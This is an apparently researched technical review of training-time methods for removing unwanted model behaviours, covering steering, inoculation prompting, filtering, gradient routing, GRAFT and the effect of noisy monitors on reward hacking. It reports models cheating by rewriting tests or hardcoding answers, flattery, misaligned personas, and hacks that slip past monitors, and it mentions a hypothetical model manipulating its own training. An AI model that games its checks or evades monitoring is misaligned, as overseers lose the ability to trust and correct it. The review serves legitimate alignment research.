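Bhalla and colleagues base their claim that steering, inoculation prompting, filtering and reward shaping all do the same job on a common training objective. A policy π is the model seen as a set of probabilities for its possible answers y to a prompt x. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over the policy's answers, π₀ is the policy before training, KL measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets the cost of moving. To solve this, define

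π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting it into the objective gives, for each prompt,

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. KL is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*. Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescales.

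Bhalla and colleagues then treat the reward as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, such as helpfulness, politeness and flattery. The exponential of a sum is a product, so each concept multiplies an answer's probability by its own factor. Removing an unwanted concept means dividing out its factor.

Suppose a model gives a plain answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time. The answers are equally helpful, but the raters' taste for flattery multiplies the flattering answer's probability by 4. The weights become 0.8 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the trained model flatters half the time. There are several ways to prevent this:

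- Reward shaping subtracts β log 4 from the reward of the flattering answer, which cancels the factor of 4.
- Filtering removes the comparisons in which flattery explains the preference, so the factor never enters the reward.
- Preventative steering and inoculation prompting make the model flatter half the time during training. It already matches what the raters prefer, so it has nothing to learn about flattery, and it returns to 20% when the developer removes the vector or instruction.

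The same arithmetic may explain why steering away from a trait during training can backfire. Suppose a vector cuts the odds of flattery from 1:4 to 1:16. To reach even odds with the vector in place, training has to multiply them by 16. Once the vector is removed, the odds become 16 × 1/4, or 4:1, and the model flatters 80% of the time. Drake and Eberstadt report a result of this kind in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026). By Nadaf's account, steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misaligned persona raised its misalignment from 24% to 51%, although each condition had only one run.

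The calculation assumes that training reaches the best policy and that what the model learned carries over unchanged after the vector is removed. In practice, the four methods give different results. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to restore refusals of harmful requests, reward shaping worked fairly consistently on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, while inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering the preferred answers towards refusal made the refusal direction less effective, and steering the rejected answers worked better.

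The argument also assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. If flattering answers tend to be polite, a flattery score will partly measure politeness, and dividing it out will make the model less polite. Bhalla and colleagues saw this with formatting, where acting against one habit, such as bold text, often reduced others too.

### Testing the explanation with planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in training data for Llama-3.1-8B: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, reluctance to take a position, and a habit of mentioning goblins in explanations. They rewrote about 87,000 responses in the instruction data, or 5%, to show a trait. They also added 13,680 preference pairs, about 5%, in which the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. They had to alter the instruction data because preference training can't easily reinforce a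 trait that the model almost never shows.

To find the directions, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write a separate set of neutral and trait-showing answers to the same prompts, then took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answers at layer 16. On 200 held-out prompts, each direction identified its trait with an F1 of at least 0.96. The researchers used the directions for steering, reward shaping and token filtering, and wrote a matching instruction for inoculation prompting.

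The planted data had a large effect. In the goblin experiment, half of the model's answers on one set of tests mentioned goblins. All four interventions reduced the traits, though token filtering suited the goblin trait, which depends on particular words, better than diffuse traits such as formality.

This supports the view that different interventions can remove the same concept, though the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew which trait they had planted, and GPT-4.1-mini wrote both the planted answers and the contrast set, which made it easier for the directions to match the trait. The preference training also used fixed pairs of answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the model keeps producing new answers and has more chances to find ones that the direction misses.

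### Finding targets that nobody named

Someone has to think of flattery before they can build a contrast set for it. Bhalla and colleagues avoided this step by using an SAE with about 65,000 features. Since a single feature can be very narrow, they grouped features that tended to be active together into 814 clusters. They then looked for clusters that separated preferred answers from rejected ones in a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs.

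They first sorted the pairs into 512 topics according to which features appeared in either answer. They ignored the raters' preferences at this stage because using them would have built the difference they wanted to test into the topics. They then scored each pair on each cluster. If a cluster has ten features, and four are active in the preferred answer while a different one is active in the rejected answer, the score is (4 − 1)/10 = 0.3.

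A positive score might just mean that preferred answers are longer and activate more features. The researchers therefore took the average score within a topic and subtracted the average across all other topics. If these averages were 0.3 and 0.1, the difference of 0.2 would suggest that raters particularly favoured the cluster in that topic. They also checked that the difference had the same sign in both halves of the data. Finally, a language model described the clusters for a person to review.

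This is how the researchers found that the dataset was teaching models to comply with unsafe requests. A related analysis, which started from clusters of similar prompts, found more specific problems. The data encouraged questionable fan fiction, flattery in answers about physics, invented links in answers on sensitive subjects, and recognition of well-known test questions. It seems unlikely that anyone would have thought to label flattery in physics answers specifically. These narrower predictions were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58 compared with 0.9 for the whole-dataset analysis.

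The preference labels this method uses don't name any misbehaviour. However, the method can only find concepts that the SAE's features represent, and it will miss behaviour that is equally common in preferred and rejected answers.

Removing the narrower problems was harder than finding them. The best intervention for each one reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Bhalla and colleagues think this is because the behaviours aren't independent concepts. Flattery about physics, for instance, combines a subject with a habit that the model shows elsewhere. They also deleted the fan fiction examples from the preference data, but training still increased the behaviour somewhat. An earlier stage of the training data contained a much larger group of similar examples.

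### What else a direction can capture

The main objection to directions is that averaging picks up anything that differs between the two sides. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as likely confounds. Suppose the first activation in the earlier example represents recklessness and the second length. The direction (0.6, 0.8) depends more on length than on recklessness. A long but careful answer at (2, 5) scores 5.2, above the threshold of 4.5.

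*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which models had to decide whether one statement contradicted or followed from another. They got contradictions right almost only when they answered "contradiction", so a direction from failure to success mostly captured a preference for that label. Using principal component analysis didn't help, because steering with the resulting direction lowered accuracy to 44.2% on pairs where one statement did follow from the other.

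Showing that a direction changes behaviour doesn't establish what the direction represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits in two models and found that many different directions had the same effect on behaviour. A developer could therefore steer successfully with a recklessness direction that also represents much besides recklessness.

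Supporters reply that these are mostly faults in the contrast set, which a developer can fix without labelling the training data. If the careful answers in the example were as long as the reckless ones, their average might be (2, 5) instead of (2, 1). The difference would then be (3, 0) and the direction (1, 0), so length would not affect the score. The long careful answer would score 2, below the new threshold of 3.5.

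Researchers can match the two sides of a contrast set very closely. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. For the contradiction task, *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity* suggests balancing the labels on both sides, swapping them, or removing the part of the direction that favours one label. These remedies work only for confounds that someone has thought of, so contrast sets also depend on anticipating them.

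Nadaf went further and kept the answers identical. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B on the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. So the difference in activations could not come from the wording, length or topic of the answer. Nadaf did this in four unrelated fields and found a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. By Nadaf's measure, about 82% of what they shared lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style, and about 90% outside one for topic.

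Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice in a narrow field while removing the subspace from its activations. Over three runs, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%, so the effect depended on which subspace was removed. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by just 36%, which suggests that it matters to remove it during training.

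This is good evidence for the original argument. Nadaf found the subspace before any of the harmful training, without labelling the training examples, and intervening on it prevented misbehaviour that those examples didn't contain. But the experiment used only one model, and the random subspace may have carried less of the model's normal activity than the one it replaced. The fine-tuned model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained to give. A developer might welcome that, but it could mean that the intervention removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, which it would need for writing fiction or recognising manipulation. Nadaf did not test whether the intervention removed this ability or only the misalignment.

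## The case for labelling some examples and confining what they teach

Other researchers also intervene inside the model, as Nadaf did, but they label as many bad examples as they can. They expect the labels to be incomplete, because any practical classifier will miss some harmful documents and any monitor will miss some cheating. So they use a label to decide which part of the model learns from an example, rather than whether the model sees the example or how much reward the example gets. This is the idea behind gradient routing, which confines what labelled bad examples teach to parameters that the developer can delete.

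Filtering out the labelled examples would be simpler than confining what they teach, but Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) argue in *Gradient Routing* that it leaves the unlabelled bad examples in the training data. If the labelled examples train one part of the network to produce the bad behaviour, the unlabelled ones may train mostly the same part. Deleting that part would then remove what both taught.

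In reinforcement learning, routing also avoids teaching the model to evade the monitor, as a penalty can. If the label affects only which parameters change, a hack earns the same reward whether or not the monitor catches it, so the reward does not favour hacks that the monitor misses.

### Expand, route and ablate

In ordinary training, software computes gradients by working backwards from the error through each layer. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced, adds a weight to each step of this calculation, and the weight can differ from one training example to the next. For an activation v and training example i, the rule is

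∂L/∂v = Σ αᵢ(v, u) · ∂L/∂u · ∂u/∂v,

where L is the loss and the sum runs over every value u that v feeds into directly. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection, so nothing behind it learns from the example by that route. The model's prediction stays the same, because the weights affect only the backward calculation.

The researchers used this to remove a topic from a model with 28 million parameters, trained on synthetic children's stories. Their forget set was every story containing a word such as "forest" or "tree", about 20% of the data. The procedure has three steps:

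1. Expand: add new units, each of which computes one activation, to certain layers of the untrained model.
2. Route: train the model on all the stories, but on selected tokens in the forget stories, reduce the learning rate of the original units in those layers. The new units then do most of the learning from those tokens.
3. Ablate: delete the new units, then train briefly on the retain set to repair the damage.

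With some of the labels missing, routing removed more of the topic than filtering did, over at least five runs. But it also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

Cloud and colleagues also found that routing a few tokens can affect related ones. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed the token "California" to a single activation in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely associated with that activation included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

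*Gradient Routing* describes an attempt to remove knowledge of virology from a 0.7-billion-parameter model by routing just 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the routed units raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After some retraining, the loss was still 0.18 above its starting point on the biology text, but only 0.03 above on the web text. When the team announced the paper on the LessWrong forum, a reader objected that the biology retraining had repeated two examples ten times, while the web retraining had used 32 different ones. The team then retrained on the original training mixture instead, and the biology loss stayed about 0.1 above its starting point. Some of the knowledge was therefore harder to restore, but the effect was smaller than first reported.

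### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking. It reserves some of the model's parameters for the harmful subject from the start and treats their three groups of training data differently:

| Training data | Making the prediction (forward pass) | Learning from the error (backward pass) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently harmful | The whole model takes part | Only the reserved parameters change |
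| Confidently harmless | The reserved parameters are set to zero | Only the other parameters change |
| Unlabelled | The whole model takes part | All parameters change |

Training on the harmless group gets the rest of the model to work without the reserved parameters, which is how the developer will eventually use it. The unlabelled group has to go through the whole model, because if the reserved parameters took no part in predicting an unlabelled harmful document, the other parameters would have to learn its content.

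The researchers used Wikipedia's own topic classifier to label articles when they tried to remove biology from their Wikipedia model. They labelled the articles it classed as biology (3.7% of the tokens) harmful and a random tenth of the other articles harmless, and left the rest unlabelled. In each of the model's blocks, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 other units. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

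The method also differs from the original in what it masks. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at the activations, while Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients normally and then discard those for the parameters they want to protect. To see why this matters, take a layer with one protected unit and one reserved unit, both receiving an input of 1. The protected unit multiplies its input by 2 on the way in and by 3 on the way out. The reserved unit multiplies by 1 both times. If the gradient at the layer's output is 1, a harmful example produces these gradients:

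| | Ordinary training | Masking activations | Masking parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected unit, incoming weight | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Protected unit, outgoing weight | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reserved unit, incoming weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reserved unit, outgoing weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passed back to earlier layers | 7 | 1 | 7 |

Masking parameters avoids two problems with masking activations. When activations are masked, the harmful example still updates the protected unit's outgoing weight. Earlier layers also receive a gradient of 1 instead of 7, which distorts the signal even for the reserved parameters there.

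The difference was large on Wikipedia. A model trained with activation masking ended up with about the same losses as a filtered model had 20% of the way through training. The original version also left some layers unmasked, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the masking.

### Routing in reinforcement learning

Cloud and colleagues first tried routing in reinforcement learning on a 5-by-5 grid, where an agent was supposed to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. In some episodes, the training software could not detect which of the two the agent had reached, and the agent's input showed which squares were being observed. Rewarding the agent for every arrival except at an observed ghost taught it to avoid observed ghosts and head for nearby unobserved ones.

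With routing, episodes observed to end at the diamond updated one module, and those observed to end at the ghost updated another. Unobserved episodes trained the network normally. When the agent used only the diamond module, it did about as well with 5% of squares observed as the other methods did with 30%. But the task was very simple, and the network had only about 273,000 parameters.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), freezes an existing model and adds two adapters, which are small sets of new units in every layer. The retain adapter is meant to learn the task, and the forget adapter the cheating. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the two adapters together add about 0.7% to the model's size.

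Each training step works as follows:

1. With both adapters on, the model gives several answers to each prompt. The environment scores them, and the monitor flags those it recognises as hacks without changing their scores.
2. The software calculates each answer's advantage, meaning how far its reward is above or below the average for that prompt. It leaves flagged answers out of the average.
3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the forget adapter, with their gradient doubled.
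4. The model also answers prompts from an "anchor" environment, ideally one where hacking is impossible, with only the retain adapter on. These answers update only the retain adapter.

After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter. The following invented group of answers shows what the changes do, again leaving out the rescaling:

| Answer | Reward | Ordinary advantage | GRAFT advantage | Adapters updated |
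|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | Both |
| Hack the monitor misses | 1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | Both |
| Hack the monitor flags | 1 | +0.4 | +0.5 | Forget only, doubled |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 | Both |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.6 | −0.5 | Both |

The ordinary advantages add up to zero over all five answers, but the retain adapter learns from only four. The advantages of those four add up to −0.4, so on balance the updates would push the retain adapter away from the model's own answers, which Ward and colleagues found bad for stability. Leaving the flagged hack out of the average makes the four advantages add up to zero.

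The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty. An unflagged answer changes two adapters, while a flagged answer changes only one. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks about half as strongly, and training would again favour the hacks the monitor misses. Adam, the standard optimiser, scales updates according to the recent size of the gradients, which would cancel some of this correction. The researchers therefore calculate that scale as if there had been no routing.

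The type of adapter also matters. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA, a common adapter that adds a small correction to an existing weight matrix, separated the behaviours less well. They think this is because two such corrections are added together. In the extreme case where each correction can be any matrix, training on an unflagged answer changes both in exactly the same way, so the two corrections tend to learn the same things. Separate units with their own incoming and outgoing weights don't have this problem.

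The main experiment used a numbers game in which Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returned both its solution and the test that checked it, so it could cheat by rewriting the test. The monitor detected only one of three known kinds of cheating, yet the model rarely cheated in any way after the researchers deleted the forget adapter.

### Absorption and its rivals

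The second row of the table is a problem for GRAFT. A hack that the monitor misses earns full reward and updates the retain adapter, so deleting the forget adapter shouldn't remove everything it taught. Selective Gradient Masking has the same difficulty with unlabelled harmful documents. Cloud and colleagues propose absorption as the explanation for why routing can still work. Their hypothesis has three parts:

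1. Routing the labelled examples creates features in the removable part of the network that are useful for a wider range of related examples.
2. When the model processes related examples without labels, these features help it predict them, which reduces the error.
3. Because the error is smaller, the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

For example, suppose the labelled documents have taught the removable parameters to predict text about viruses. The model can then use those parameters to predict an unlabelled article about influenza fairly well, so its other parameters learn less from the article.

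How much the retain adapter learns from undetected hacks depends roughly on how many appear in training, how large an update each one causes, and what share of that update goes to the retain adapter. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible mechanisms, each of which reduces one of these quantities.

- Preempting exploration reduces the number. If the model already earns full reward with a hack that the monitor flags, it gains little from trying another kind.
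- Inoculation reduces the size of each update. If the forget adapter already makes an undetected hack likely, the model has little left to learn from it, as with preventative steering and inoculation prompting.
- Absorption reduces the retain adapter's share. An undetected hack may strengthen hacking features that already exist in the forget adapter instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter.

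Cloud and colleagues use "absorption" in a sense that includes the reduction in error that Ward and colleagues call inoculation, while Ward and colleagues use it only for how an update is divided between the two adapters. Evidence against absorption in this narrower sense would not refute much of the original hypothesis.

### Evidence for absorption

Shilov and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for absorption. Spanish was the language to remove from their bilingual model. They turned off all masking, gave the model new stories, and measured the size of the gradient relative to the size of the parameters for each story. Spanish stories produced larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the rest of the model, and English stories did the opposite. The reserved parameters also responded much more strongly to Spanish than to English. They conclude that absorption occurs.

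The measurements by Shilov and colleagues don't fully support absorption. The unreserved parameters responded almost as strongly to Spanish as to English, although absorption predicts that they would learn little from Spanish. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size. The measure is also relative, and the reserved parameters are a small part of the model, so a large relative change in them could still be a small share of the total change. Spanish and English also use mostly different words, so they may be easier for a network to separate than honest and dishonest solutions to the same problem.

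The results in reinforcement learning are less favourable. Ward and colleagues looked for the same separation in exploratory runs with small models and found that gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the two adapters. They did not report the details, so this is weak evidence against the narrower version of absorption, at least in those environments.

The alternatives don't explain everything either. Preempting exploration fits the results of the numbers game, where the model learned the hack that the monitor flagged and the other kinds never became common. It can't explain the results in some smaller environments, where the model kept producing undetected hacks throughout training. It also can't explain an experiment in which Qwen3-32B learned from a fixed set of recorded solutions, since the model had no chance to explore. GRAFT did better than a frozen inoculation adapter in that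 experiment, which suggests that inoculation by a fixed adapter isn't the whole explanation. However, the comparison used only one run per method and 99 test tasks.

Other experiments test individual parts of the hypothesis. The California result supports the first part, since features learned from one token came to represent related tokens. Ward and colleagues found something similar after training Qwen3-8B on the numbers game. With both adapters on, the model cheated on 39.6% of a new set of programming problems, averaged over eight runs, compared with 11.5% for the original model. It mostly cheated by writing the expected answers into its program, which was impossible in the numbers game. Deleting the forget adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%, so the adapter had learned something more general than the flagged hack. But the increase in cheating depended on the new prompts looking much like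 the training prompts. In four of five variants that differed more, the model with both adapters cheated about as often as the original.

A comparison with an older method, DEMix, supports the second part. DEMix gives each kind of data its own module and uses only one module per layer at a time. When Cloud and colleagues applied it to the forest stories, unlabelled forest stories went through the module for ordinary stories, so the forest module couldn't help predict them. Deleting the forest module removed the topic only when every forest story had a label.

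*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the latest pretraining study, reports that routing removed more than filtering did when half the labels were missing. It attributes this to absorption, but lists as an open question whether that explanation would hold up under direct investigation. Routing clearly limits what some unlabelled examples teach, but the reason remains uncertain, so it is hard to predict when routing will fail. If what the forget adapter learns from flagged hacks doesn't carry over to a different kind of hack, none of the three mechanisms offers much protection once the model starts using that kind.

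### What routing costs

Routing usually makes the final model somewhat worse at everything else. Shilov and colleagues express this loss as training compute, much as Rathi and Radford did. On general Wikipedia topics, their 254-million-parameter model lost the equivalent of 5% or 6% of its training compute (they give both figures). The filtered models improved by 10% to 15% on the same measure, because they had the same training budget and used it on general articles instead of the removed ones. The loss from routing was larger in the bilingual experiment, where the final model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

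In return, routing removed more biology than a filter that dropped only biology articles, and kept more of the related subjects than a stricter filter that dropped those too. The biology-only filter left a model with biology performance equivalent to 5% of the original compute, while routing left 1%. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, routing lost 38%, compared with 7% for the biology-only filter and 67% for the stricter one. These figures compare losses on text in fairly small models, so they may not carry over to practical tasks.

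The loss in general performance also depends on the design. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that isolates what a model learns from each source. A model trained this way averaged 56.0% on four general tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, a difference well within the margin of error.

GRAFT also often does worse on the intended task than a penalty does, and Ward and colleagues identify two likely reasons. Honest answers update both adapters, so some of the skill they teach may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. And since GRAFT doesn't discourage hacking during training, the model may come to hack every time, leaving no honest answers to learn from.

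The second problem occurred in a number-sorting task for a model with 135 million parameters. The model earned extra reward for copying the list without sorting it, and the researchers had removed an instruction that helped it recognise the prompts where copying wasn't rewarded. It copied the list on those prompts too and never learned to sort. A penalty worked slightly better because it removed the incentive for some of the copying. The researchers suggest that developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

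GRAFT may also need anchor data, because the other updates never train the model in the form the developer will deploy. In the numbers game, anchor training made little difference. The deployed model solved 79.2% of problems with it and 77.8% without it, compared with 60.2% before training. In two of six smaller environments, however, leaving out anchor training reduced task performance to nearly zero, and in another it reduced performance below the original model's level.

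A developer may not have a similar environment in which hacking is impossible. Ward and colleagues had trouble designing suitable environments for the small models, so they used the original environment with a penalty on flagged hacks for the anchor updates. This works, but the penalty brings back some of the pressure to evade the monitor, which GRAFT was designed to avoid.

### Routing compared with filtering

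Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, gives three reasons to prefer routing for dangerous knowledge. The first is that routing still works when some labels are missing. If the removable part of the model already contains a dangerous fact, the model can use that copy instead of storing another elsewhere. Nardo adds that the removable part must be large enough to hold the knowledge.

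Second, developers may want several versions of a model. A biosecurity laboratory might need virology but not hacking skills, while a security company might need the reverse. N subjects have 2ᴺ combinations, so covering every combination of four subjects by filtering would require 16 models. With routing, a developer could train one model with four removable modules and switch each on or off.

Third, developers could gradually weaken a module to study how a model uses dangerous knowledge. For instance, they could reduce its knowledge of how developers test models and see whether it behaves differently in tests.

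Roland and colleagues later tested the second idea. Their method, GRAM, gives each restricted subject its own module. Text on that subject always updates its module and updates the shared parameters only some of the time. They trained models with 800 million parameters on general text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, with three runs per method. By switching modules, one GRAM model closely matched five separately filtered models using a fifth of the training compute. Virology performance also stayed the same with all four modules on, a configuration never used in training. Turning a module up gradually restored performance on its subject without affecting general performance, which is the kind of control Nardo's third reason requires.

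When every document had a correct label, GRAM removed only about as much as filtering did. Training one model on filtered data and adding a LoRA adapter for each restricted subject also removed about as much, and it needs no routing. GRAM was better when half the labels were missing or several subjects were switched on at once. The results held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. As model size increased, performance on a removed subject fell further behind that of an ordinary model, but Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better at the subject in absolute terms.

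Sanderson, one of several people who objected to Nardo's argument, points out that leading developers care a great deal about performance, and that routing reduced it in the original experiments while filtering didn't. The compute figures from Wikipedia suggest a modest overhead, but they support Sanderson's point that routing does worse than filtering. An earlier commenter on *Gradient Routing* had doubted that the overhead of such methods could ever fall below a factor of ten. Later results look much better, at least for small models.

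Sanderson also noted that filtered models were known to resist retraining, while nobody had shown the same for routed ones. Shilov and colleagues have since tested this on their Wikipedia model. Restoring its biology knowledge took 92 million tokens, the same as after the stricter filter and slightly more than the 85 million needed after filtering out only biology articles. The routed model relearned faster at first than an equally capable model trained with the biology-only filter, which suggests routing had removed some of that knowledge only superficially.

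A commenter writing as "the gears to ascension" objected that gradients pass back through the removable parameters to earlier layers, which could then learn the dangerous material. The commenter gave about a 63% chance that the whole network would still learn significantly more of the bad behaviour than it would under filtering. This is a reasonable concern about the original method, which routed gradients in only some layers. Selective Gradient Masking covers every block, so labelled harmful examples can't change the protected parameters in earlier blocks. Unlabelled harmful examples still can, and the method depends on absorption to handle them.

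Another commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* imagined a model that deliberately influences its own training. If it could tell which examples would be routed, it might behave badly on the others to shape the rest of the network. None of these experiments tests for this. Such behaviour would require a far more capable model than any used here, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with Nardo's proposal to put standard marker strings in dangerous documents, since the model could read the markers too.

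## How much random labelling error each approach tolerates

Cloud and colleagues designed gradient routing for incomplete labels, but developers who use penalties or filters also have to work with some wrong labels. Random errors are the simplest kind to study, and researchers can create them by flipping a random share of correct labels. These errors follow no pattern that a model could learn to exploit, so the experiments measure the effect of error without the systematic blind spots of real detectors.

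The damage from random labelling errors depends on how training uses the labels. Errors in a penalty partly cancel out because it is applied to thousands of answers, but a filter keeps or removes each document only once, and the model learns from every harmful document that gets through.

### Why a noisy penalty can still work

Suppose a monitor flags a share t of cheating answers (the true-positive rate, or recall) and a share f of honest ones (the false-positive rate). If each flag costs P points, cheating answers lose Pt on average and honest answers lose Pf. Compared with honesty, cheating therefore loses

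P(t − f).

Suppose a monitor flags cheating with probability t and honest behaviour with probability f, and each flag carries a penalty P. Let G be the extra reward that cheating would earn on average without the monitor. Honesty earns more reward on average as long as P(t − f) is greater than G. If t is greater than f, random errors weaken the penalty but don't turn it into a reward for cheating.

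When researchers flip labels at random to give a monitor an accuracy of a, t equals a and f equals 1 − a, so t − f is 2a − 1. The penalty therefore keeps 80% of its force at 90% accuracy, 40% at 70% accuracy, and none at 50% accuracy.

Wong and colleagues work through an example from their programming environment, where passing the tests earns 3.0 points, code that compiles earns 0.5, and the penalty is 3.0. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it. When cheating starts to rise quickly, the model solves about 35% of problems, so without a monitor an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points, which is 1.95 less than a successful cheat.

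With a 90%-accurate monitor, cheating is worth 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, and an honest attempt is worth 1.55 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. The same calculation gives the values for other accuracies:

| Monitor accuracy | Average reward for cheating | Average reward for trying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 82.5% | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 |

Wong and colleagues give only the 90% values. They say the false alarms occur on correct attempts, but the value of 1.25 for trying is right only if the monitor penalises 10% of all honest attempts. If it penalised only correct ones, trying would be worth about 1.45, but cheating is worth less than trying in both cases.

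The break-even accuracy of 82.5% depends on how often the model succeeds. If it solves a share s of problems, cheating has an advantage of 3(1 − s), and the break-even accuracy is 1 − s/2. Before training, the model solved about 20% of the problems, so the break-even accuracy was 90%. On a problem that it never solves, only a perfect monitor would remove the incentive to cheat. The training algorithm compares answers to the same problem, so cheating can earn more reward than not cheating on the hardest problems even if it earns less on average. Raising the penalty to 4 points lowers the break-even accuracy for a problem the model never solves to 87.5%.

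A penalty can work even if most of the answers flagged for it are honest. Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in only 9 of every 10,000 answers. A 90%-accurate monitor would flag about 8 of those, along with about 999 honest answers, so its precision would be below 1%. But it would flag 90% of cheating answers and only 10% of honest ones, so t − f would still be 0.8. A filter with the same precision would discard more than a hundred harmless examples for every bad one.

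Averaging protects activation directions in a similar way. If a share e of the pairs in a contrast set have their labels swapped, the difference between the two averages is multiplied by 1 − 2e but keeps pointing the same way. In the earlier example, swapping 10% of the pairs changes the difference between reckless and careful answers from (3, 4) to (2.4, 3.2) on average, and dividing by its length still gives (0.6, 0.8). This assumes enough pairs for chance differences to cancel out, and a few swapped pairs could distort a very small set.

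### Reward hacking under noisy monitors

Wong and colleagues tested simulated monitors with 90%, 70% and 50% accuracy, training Qwen3-4B with each monitor in ten runs of 400 steps. Models trained with more accurate monitors hacked rewards less and programmed better. The 90% and 70% monitors did at least as well as a real probe and a language-model judge of the same or higher accuracy.

The probe can fairly be compared with the simulated 70% monitor. On test answers from the programming environment, the probe caught 51% of cheating answers and flagged 9.6% of the others, so its t − f was 0.41, close to the monitor's 0.40. The two penalties should therefore have been about equally strong on average, which supports the researchers' view that random mistakes do less harm than mistakes a model can learn to exploit.

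The results don't follow the break-even calculation exactly. *Steering RL Training*, the 2025 study of an earlier version of the environment, trained three models for 200 steps in each setting. With a penalty and a 90%-accurate monitor, one of the three runs ended in reward hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15%. That run was apparently the only penalty run in the study to finish above 20%. So all three penalty runs with the 70%-accurate monitor seem to have finished below 20%, although by the calculation cheating should have earned more reward than not cheating.

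Chance is one likely reason, because the calculation describes an average over many cheating answers and cheating starts out rare. In the run that failed, the monitor missed a few cheating answers at around step 50, which raised the average reward for cheating above the overall average. If a step contains five cheating answers, a 90%-accurate monitor has a 41% chance of missing at least one, and a single miss raises their average reward from 0.5 to 1.1. Three runs are therefore too few to rank the two monitors. Cheating might also have started in some of the runs if they had continued longer.

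By about step 100, roughly 50 of the 256 answers in each step were cheating attempts, and their average reward had settled near 0.8. Most honest attempts failed and earned only 0.5, so training kept favouring cheating over failure. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but they warn that it would also punish wrongly flagged honest answers more severely.

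Even at the standard penalty, false alarms reduced performance, and models trained with less accurate monitors solved fewer problems afterwards. The penalty applies to a whole answer, so a false alarm may teach the model to avoid harmless parts of a correct program. Screening did less damage. At equal monitor accuracy, screened models solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than penalised ones, averaged over simulated and real monitors.

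Screening handles missed cheating worse than a penalty does. A penalty lowers the reward of the cheating answers it catches, which offsets the reward of those it misses. Screening drops the caught answers, so they have no effect, while each missed one still earns 3.5 points and becomes more likely. Screening that misses cheating at random can slow the growth of cheating, but it can't reverse it at any accuracy below 100%. False alarms also leave fewer honest answers in the update, which gives each missed cheat more weight. In *Steering RL Training*, four screening runs and one penalty run ended with more than 20% reward hacking, although these counts include runs with real monitors.

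### Filtering with noisy labels

Filtering has the same weakness as screening, because the model learns in full from whatever the filter misses. Suppose a fifth of a billion-token corpus is medical and a developer has perfect labels. Flipping 10% of the labels at random would leave 20 million medical tokens in the training data and remove 80 million harmless ones. Because the errors are random, those 20 million tokens would be a representative sample of the medical text and touch on most of its subjects.

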